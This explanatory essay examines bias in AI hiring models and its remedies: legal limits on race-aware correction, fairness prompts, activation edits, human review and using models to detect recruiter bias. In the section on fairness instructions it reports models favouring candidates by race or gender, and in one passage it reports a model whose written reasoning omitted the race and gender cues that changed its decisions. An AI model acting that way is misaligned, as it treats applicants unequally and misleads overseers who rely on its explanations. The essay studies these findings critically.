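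The ban applies even when different treatment would make a test more accurate. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) describes a hypothetical city where a written exam predicts success only for white candidates and a field test predicts it only for nonwhite candidates. The city might sensibly weight the written exam at 75% for white candidates and 25% for nonwhite candidates. According to the article, that would still break the law. Using a separate model for each gender looks legally vulnerable for the same reason.

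Reweighting is different because every applicant is scored by the same model and held to the same cutoff. The 1991 ban doesn't mention training data, and lawyers disagree about whether a developer may consider race during training.

### Who gains from a correction

Closing the gap between women and men can still leave a gap among women. Suppose half the qualified women in a field describe their work much as the men do, and the model gives the other half lower scores.

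| | Women who write like the men | Other women | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under the old cutoff | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 25% |
| Pass under a lower cutoff for women | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40% |

If 40% of qualified men pass, the second row satisfies an auditor who compares women with men. But two thirds of the women who gained from the change already resembled the majority, and the half of women who don't resemble it still pass at only 20%. Lowering a cutoff lets more people pass without changing how they are ranked. The split between the two halves depends on where the cutoff is set, and a very low one would let nearly everyone through.

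To measure this, Cheng and Mackey and their co-authors trained another model to guess from the wording of a biography whether its subject was a woman. Among the women in each occupation, they checked whether more feminine wording raised or lowered the occupation model's score. The last column of the earlier table shows how the results varied across occupations, with 0 meaning no pattern. The 0.85 for separate cutoffs means that the more male-dominated the occupation, the more a woman's score tended to benefit from masculine wording. An uncorrected model has the same figure because changing the cutoff doesn't change how the women are ranked.

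Lab Manager's *Algorithms for Hiring*, a reprinted university press release, gives the example of a model that associated the word "empowerment" with women. The model was less likely to identify female surgeons as surgeons if they used the word.

Adversarial training weakened the pattern but left the widest gap between women and men, so a developer may have to choose which problem to reduce.

Some gendered words are also relevant to the job. "Computer" leans slightly masculine in these biographies, but it legitimately helps identify software engineers. When the researchers left job-relevant words out of the measure, the figure for separate cutoffs fell from 0.85 to 0.60, and for BERT it fell from 0.46 to about zero. The finding is therefore well supported for the simpler models but doubtful for the most capable one they tested. The models were also tested on guessing occupations, which is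 only a stand-in for choosing whom to hire.

### Telling the model to be fair

An employer who rents a language model can't retrain it, but can add an instruction to the prompt. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their five models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women's advantage fell from 0.162 points to 0.137, a change that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 0.07 points, so at best the instruction removed less than half of the gap. Llama 3.3 70B showed a clear preference for women only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better.

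Older models responded no more reliably. Gerszberg and colleagues asked the models to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion", to give reasons, or both. Neither request consistently reduced the gender gaps, and one of these prompts made a Llama 2 model up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man. Asking for reasons also made the models between 15% and 40% less likely to hire anyone, so an employer who added such a request to make hiring fairer could change its standards for every applicant.

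Instructions can also appear to work in a test and then fail in use. Karvonen and Marks had models screen real IT résumés under four different warnings against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompt gave no details about the employer, the racial gaps were about two percentage points or less. The researchers then kept the warnings and added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, all details an employer might well include. With these additions, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o selected Black candidates for interviews more often than white ones, by 6 to 9 points. For Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11.

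The three commercial models favoured Black and female candidates about as much after the researchers deleted the praise for diversity from Meta's page, which suggests that the praise wasn't the main cause of the tilt. Having the models reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Every version in the main comparison included a warning, so the comparison can't show whether the warnings helped slightly, did nothing or contributed to the tilt. The prompts also left out detailed job descriptions. The experiment does show that an employer can't assume a fairness instruction that works in a short prompt will also work in a longer one.

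Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal numbers, its activations. They gave the model short invented texts about, for example, Black and white people, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations vary with race. They then found the midpoint, b, between the groups' average positions on that direction. While the model reads a résumé, the edit changes each set of activations v to:

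v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose texts about Black people average 2 on this scale and texts about white people average 6. The edit moves every résumé to the midpoint, 4, wherever it started, and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers made the same edit for gender, and applied both edits at every layer of the model and every word of the prompt.

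The researchers tested the edit on four open-weight models, using realistic prompts where the warnings had failed. The remaining gaps were usually below one point and never above 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that mentioned a Black or white college, even though the researchers had built it from texts unrelated to those colleges. This makes it more likely that the models had been reacting to race rather than some other difference between the colleges, such as prestige.

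Editing the models to remove bias lowered their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. In settings with no bias to remove, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8%. Neither test measures whether the edited models still pick the better candidates. A cruder edit that moved every résumé to zero instead of the midpoint made the Gemma-3 models stop giving usable answers.

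This remedy has the best results of those covered here for language models, but customers of a closed model such as Claude or GPT would need the developer to apply it. The experiment also covered only two races and two genders.

### Having a person check

An organisation can take a decision away from the software, as Twitter did when it stopped cropping most photos. Employers more often keep the software and add a human check. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

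Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether such a check catches racial bias. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 Americans recruited online. For each job, a participant saw five male candidates and had four minutes to choose three for an interview. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which helped disguise the purpose of the study. Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set these recommendations themselves, and based the "moderate" level of bias on how real models had ranked such résumés.

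Participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, so they always chose two from one racial group and one from the other. The table shows how often the two were white for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | How often the software favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | – | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
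| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference of their own here, but they reproduced the software's moderate bias almost exactly, whichever race it favored, and resisted only a little when the bias was total. The 90% figure corresponds to a 95% chance of an interview for each qualified white man and 55% for each of the others, an impact ratio of about 0.58. It is not the share of chosen candidates who were white.

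Participants who rated the software's advice as poor still shifted their choices substantially towards it when it favoured nonwhite candidates for well-paid jobs. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links race with status. This group chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

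The four candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the software's advice. Recruiters might override it more often if it recommended someone clearly weaker. Most participants were also not professionals, and they picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of trials, which the researchers then excluded. Experienced recruiters may pay more attention, though they also have far more files to read.

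Relying on human reviewers to catch bias is a serious problem for employers. A biased system does much of its harm among applicants of similar quality, where a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time has no reason to object. The bias shows up only when someone looks at many decisions together.

### Is a tilt towards a disadvantaged group a fault?

Several newer models favour women or Black-sounding names. One common explanation is overcorrection, where a change meant to remove a bias against a group creates a bias in its favour. People disagree about whether a small bias of this kind needs fixing.

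Those who call it a fault focus on the individual applicant, and argue that a man who loses an interview to an otherwise identical woman because of his name has the same complaint as a woman in the reverse case. US employment law largely takes this view. It protects "any individual", and an employer generally breaks the law if race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision, whichever group benefits.

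Some people think a model's bias could help offset that of recruiters. If recruiters still favour white-sounding names, a model that favours other names might make the final outcome more equal. Another argument is that a woman who faced more obstacles than a man but has the same résumé may well be the stronger candidate.

The first of these arguments depends on the size of the tilt. Suppose a model screens applicants, and recruiters then call back 25.1% of the white applicants it advances and 23.0% of the Black ones, which were the overall rates in the large experiment on US employers. If the model advances 50% of white applicants, it must advance 54.6% of Black applicants to cancel the recruiters' gap. None of the 14 language models that Gao and colleagues compared tilted that far. A small share of companies also accounted for much of the discrimination, so a uniform tilt would do too little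 at those companies and favour Black applicants at companies that already treated everyone alike.

If the argument from merit is right, women should outperform men who had equally good résumés when hired. An employer could check this, but none of the experiments on language models did. A tilt that comes from a model's training also wasn't fitted to any such evidence, and it can jump from 2 points to 11 when someone pastes in a company description. Even for people who support deliberate preferences, this is a poor way to implement one, because nobody has chosen its size or said whom it should help.

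A harder dispute concerns changes that treat every applicant alike but which a developer makes because of how they affect a group. Suppose two screening models predict performance equally well, but one rejects fewer Black applicants. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that an employer who removes an unnecessary barrier has not preferred anyone. On that view, choosing the model that rejects fewer Black applicants is not discrimination.

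The US Justice Department disagrees. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), its Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it harms the members of the group who are "balanced down". The office also argues that judging employers by unequal results pushes them into making such changes. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which risked a lawsuit if it used the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, and discriminated by race when it threw the results out.

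The opinion states the executive branch's view and is not a court ruling. It is in tension with the statute, under which an employer can be liable for refusing to adopt an alternative that serves the employer's purpose equally well and has less disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that rule, though it wants plaintiffs to meet a high standard of proof. An employer choosing between the two models could therefore face a claim whether it ignores the racial gap or acts because of it.

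## Does correcting a model expose distorted human practices?

An employer who corrects a hiring model that favoured men can't conclude from its bias alone that the recruiters whose decisions it learned from also favoured men. The bias may have come from what the model was trained to predict, a skewed pool of applicants or later training. More convincing evidence of human misjudgement has come from applicants whom a model rated higher than recruiters did and who then did well.

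### The argument that software makes discrimination easier to prove

In their 2019 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues start from the premise that it is hard to find out why people make the decisions they do. Someone accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or not know them. In one experiment they cite, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet consistently denied that the others had influenced them. Recruiters may be no better at explaining their decisions, since an eye-tracking study found that they spent an average of six seconds on each résumé.

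Software, by contrast, leaves a record of its developers' choices. If a police force uses a model to choose recruits, a model that predicts how many arrests applicants will make will favour different people from one that predicts how well they will get on with residents. The developer chooses what to predict, which past officers to include in the data, and which facts about them the model may use. An investigator can examine these choices and rerun the model on altered files without understanding the code.

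She can then trace a gap to its source. Suppose a data-entry firm's model is trained to predict hours spent at work, and it favours men. If the gap shrinks when she retrains the model to predict the amount of data entered, the original target was at least partly responsible. She can test the inputs and the training procedure in the same way. Any gap that remains may reflect disadvantages that arose before anyone applied.

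Discrimination becomes easier to prove only if companies have to store the data and the programs and let investigators examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, detection could become even harder than it is now. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) also makes the benefit depend on legal and regulatory changes. The argument fits hiring software better than search engines or advert delivery systems, which may be retrained so often that nobody keeps a copy of each version.

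Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies he worked on. The résumé experiment in Boston and Chicago took months to produce results, whereas in the study of health software that predicted patients' costs, his team could check what the program would do with each of many thousands of patients. The résumé experiment found bias on average but did not identify which firms were responsible, and training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have modest effects at best. For the health software, his team built a corrected prototype and offered health systems free help. Mullainathan compares this to photography, where it is easier to fix a camera that doesn't register dark skin than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

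These arguments are about decisions made with the help of software. To use the software as evidence about people who decided without it, someone also has to show that the model's bias came from them. For instance, the health software's scores reflected lower spending on Black patients, but no one could tell from the scores how much of that was due to doctors.

### When a model can improve on biased recruiters

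A model trained on biased decisions can end up less biased than the people who made them. Whether it does depends on how inconsistent those people were, according to *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020).

Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose between two types of candidate and can interview only one. They dislike the stronger type, 60% of whom would pass the interview, and prefer the weaker type, 30% of whom would pass. Now and then a good mood or a change of recruiter leads them to pick the stronger type anyway. The company records only who passed, so a candidate whom nobody interviewed looks the same as one who failed. The model therefore learns this figure for each type:

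recorded success rate = how often recruiters choose that type × share who would pass

| How often recruiters choose the stronger type | Recorded success, stronger type | Recorded success, weaker type | Type the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | Weaker |
| 25% of the time | 15% | 22.5% | Weaker |
| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | Stronger |

If the recruiters are perfectly consistent, the model copies their bias. If they choose the stronger type 25% of the time, the model makes matters worse by always choosing the weaker type. At 40%, the model always chooses the stronger type, although the recruiters usually didn't. The switch comes at one third in this example. It would come at a quarter if only 20% of the weaker type could pass, because a model needs less inconsistency to correct a bigger mistake.

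Some bias remains even then. At 40%, the stronger type looks a third better than the weaker type in the records, but it is actually twice as good. A model that departs from the recruiters' habits will also fit their past decisions poorly, so engineers who reject poorly fitting models may miss the cases where software could help most.

Cowgill tested the theory at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on four years of applications to predict which would lead to a job offer. Over about a year, the model picked out about 800 of roughly 40,000 applicants. A computer then gave each of them a 50% chance of a guaranteed interview, and human screeners assessed the rest as usual. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

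The random choice made it possible to observe how people the screeners would have rejected performed. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates both the model and the screeners liked, and 18% more likely to accept. Those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted.

The model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less elite colleges, and people with no referral or previous experience. The largest gains came from candidates whom screeners had usually rejected but treated inconsistently, as the theory predicts.

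This is good evidence that the screeners were rejecting strong applicants, but weaker evidence that they were prejudiced against women or minorities, because they may have cared more about referrals and college names. The experiment also covered only one job in one location, and the 2020 draft leaves out some of the detailed results.

Cowgill's work also suggests that a model's internal weights aren't enough to judge its effect on applicants. A model that penalises inexperienced applicants can still help them if the screeners it replaces penalised them more. Removing the penalty might help those applicants further, but the penalty doesn't show that the model made their position worse.

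### Trying unfamiliar candidates on purpose

Cowgill's model depended on accidental exceptions to the recruiters' habits. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a model designed to select unfamiliar candidates. They compared a Fortune 500 company's recruiters with two models, using applications to the company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

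The standard model ranked applicants by the estimated chance that the company would hire them if it interviewed them. The exploring model ranked them by the highest plausible value of that chance. Suppose two applicants both have an estimated chance of 20%, but the plausible range is 18% to 22% for one and 10% to 30% for the other. The exploring model ranks the second higher, because interviewing that applicant might reveal a good hire and will give the model more data about similar applicants.

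| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | Estimated share of those chosen whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models also chose more women than the recruiters did. The hiring figures for the models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. For those applicants, Li and colleagues used the results of similar applicants who were interviewed.

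That method would mislead if recruiters could spot promise that was not recorded in the data. The researchers tested this using the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. If screeners had such insight, the applicants whom strict screeners let through should have done better than those whom lenient ones let through, but they did no better.

The exploring model's results suggest that the company could have interviewed more Black and Hispanic applicants while making better use of its interviews, which is evidence of misjudgement by the recruiters. But the two models used the same company's records and differed almost sixfold in the share of Black and Hispanic applicants they chose, with the recruiters' share in between. An outsider could not have learned from either model's choices how the recruiters behaved.

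### AI scores and women in tech recruitment

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two experiments on recruiting a web developer. In one, people who worked in the tech industry scored women's applications substantially lower than men's when they could see the names, but equally when they couldn't. The gap also disappeared when evaluators saw both the names and scores from a commercial AI tool. The AI scores helped correct the bias, but the researchers exposed it by hiding the names, which they could have done without any AI.

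In the other experiment, researchers told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that a hiring team would. Women were more likely to complete the application if they expected AI, and men were less likely. Surveys suggested that this was partly because applicants expected different amounts of bias from AI and from people.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared people and software more directly than earlier work by three of the same economists. Professional recruiters and a widely used AI tool scored 1,019 recorded interviews for three tech jobs.

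| | All interviewees | Recruiters' top 10% | AI tool's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 42.2% |
| Underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic | 32% | 30.0% | 42.0% |

The vendor had trained the tool on more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, yet its preferences were the opposite of these recruiters'. The table alone can't show whose judgement was distorted, though the recruiters' shortlist was closer than the tool's to the make-up of the whole group.

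To find out whether the AI or the recruiters judged applicants better, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for the AI score. But neither method predicted much, since even the AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job.

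Better prediction overall doesn't prove that women deserved their higher AI scores. A more direct test would compare how often men and women with the same score later found jobs. If the women found jobs less often, the tool might have overrated them, or other employers might have underrated them. The recruiters also watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool used only transcripts, so voices or faces may explain some of the disagreement between them and the tool.

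The clearest signs of human error were unrelated to gender or race. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated with their scores for later answers at above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the AI tool. This suggests that first impressions affected how recruiters scored the rest of the interview. Their scores also tended to rise over the day, although the recruiters received the applicants in random order.

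Better scoring can't help applicants who drop out before anyone assesses them. Only 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, while 85% of those who faced no interview confirmed they were still interested. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the interview.

### Is a biased model a mirror?

A biased model is often described as a mirror of the people behind it, a description that fits the program at St George's medical school but fits today's language models badly. The St George's program was adjusted by its author until its scores closely matched the selection panel's. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Language models, by contrast, have changed a lot in a few years, and many newer ones favour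 women or Black-sounding names. In a benchmark that Hoffstedde and colleagues describe, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

A model may be biased in the same direction as society but to a greater degree. When one model invented academics' CVs, it gave women tenure less often than universities do. Using such a model to measure a human practice would overstate the bias.

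A fair model isn't evidence of fair recruiters either. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a model acting as a recruiter gave very little weight to freelancers' gender or ethnicity. The study leaves a systematic comparison with human recruiters to future work, so it doesn't show whether they do the same.

Some corrections to a model may reveal where its bias came from. A developer who edits the model's activations or moves a cutoff can remove a gap between groups without learning its cause. Retraining can reveal more. If the gap disappears when the developer changes only what the model is trained to predict, the original target is the likely cause. If it disappears only when the developer leaves one office's decisions out of the training data, that office deserves a closer look, though its applicants may have differed from those at other offices.

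### What would show that the people are biased

Better evidence would come from having recruiters and a model judge the same applications, then tracking what happens to all the applicants, including those either one rejected. An employer that tracks only the people it hires never learns about the good applicants it missed. Cowgill addressed this problem with random interviews, and Avery and colleagues followed applicants' careers elsewhere.

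Comparing only people with identical records can also hide discrimination. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The US Supreme Court found in 1971 that the rule had little relation to job performance. An analyst who compared only employees with the same schooling could have missed the harm, because the schooling requirement caused it.

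*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people with the same expected outcome instead. In hiring, an analyst would use all available information to estimate each applicant's future productivity. She would then check whether applicants with equal estimates had equal chances of getting the job, and how wrong the estimates would have to be to overturn the result. The method works for decisions by people or software, so it can compare the two on the same scale.

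Jung and colleagues demonstrated it on police stops in New York. Officers frisked Black pedestrians in 57% of stops and white pedestrians in 44%. Adjusting for everything recorded before the frisk reduced the gap from 13 percentage points to between 3 and 4. But some of the recorded reasons, such as "furtive movements", were related to race and did little to predict who had a weapon. When the researchers compared people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points. The police data share a weakness with hiring data, since nobody knows what officers would have found on the people they didn't frisk. But a large gap remained even when the researchers allowed for substantial errors in their estimates.

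A simpler test looks only at how well the selected people do, and it can wrongly suggest that a company set a higher bar for one group. Suppose a company hires everyone with at least a 60% chance of doing well. Among those hired, half the men have a 60% chance and half have a 90% chance, while all the women have a 90% chance. The women will do better on average, which may look like evidence of a higher bar for women even though everyone faced the same one.

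Gaebler and Goel (2025) doubted the simple test because it indicated discrimination against white people in a third of California's large law enforcement agencies. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, they recommend looking at selection rates as well. In the hiring example, their test would suggest discrimination against women only if the company also hired women at a lower rate than men.

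### Objections to using software as a detector

One objection is that vendors and employers keep their data secret, and a court has already let Workday withhold its bias tests. Supporters of the argument accept that access is essential. Mullainathan points out that financial firms already have to preserve and report detailed records while protecting commercial secrets, and he calls for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors. Record-keeping rules like California's help, but they don't give researchers access to the records. Secrecy therefore undermines the claim that software already makes discrimination easy to prove, but not the claim that it could.

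A company can also scrap a biased tool and keep hiring as it did before. Ending Amazon's recruiting project did not in itself change how its recruiters chose people. But a company can use a model to check its recruiters without giving the model control over hiring. It could run the model on applications that recruiters have rejected, then interview a random sample of those the model rates highly. If many of these applicants pass, the recruiters are missing good people. The check requires extra interviews, but persuading a company to look for evidence that could later be used against it may be harder.

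Biased outcome data are a more basic problem. In Cowgill's example, once interviewers wrongly fail half of the candidates of the stronger type who deserve to pass, recruiters' inconsistency can no longer lead the model to prefer that type. Job performance data can also mislead. A hostile workplace may make women less productive, and a model that predicts performance there will rate women lower without showing that the workplace is the cause.

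Such bias doesn't always undermine a finding. If interviewers share the screeners' prejudice against a group, but the people the screeners rejected still pass unusually often, that prejudice can't explain their success, because it would have lowered their pass rate. Biased outcomes are therefore more likely to hide this kind of human error than to create false evidence of it. When the group does badly, the data are much harder to interpret.

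A second measure can sometimes help correct a biased one. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine that teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race than their later college grades justify. Only a model with access to race could learn to adjust for this. The adjustment depends on grades being less biased than letters, and the law may not allow a college to use race this way.

The last objection is that looking for bias in software draws attention away from the institutions that use it. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* cites research in which sexist decisions by recruitment software made people less angry than sexist decisions by human resources experts. A company might therefore find it convenient to blame its software. Kleinberg and colleagues would answer that people chose the software's target and training data, so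 investigating the software properly also means investigating those people.

That answer covers the people who build and buy the tool, but not everything that shaped their data. Mullainathan concedes that better algorithms won't resolve deep structural bias.
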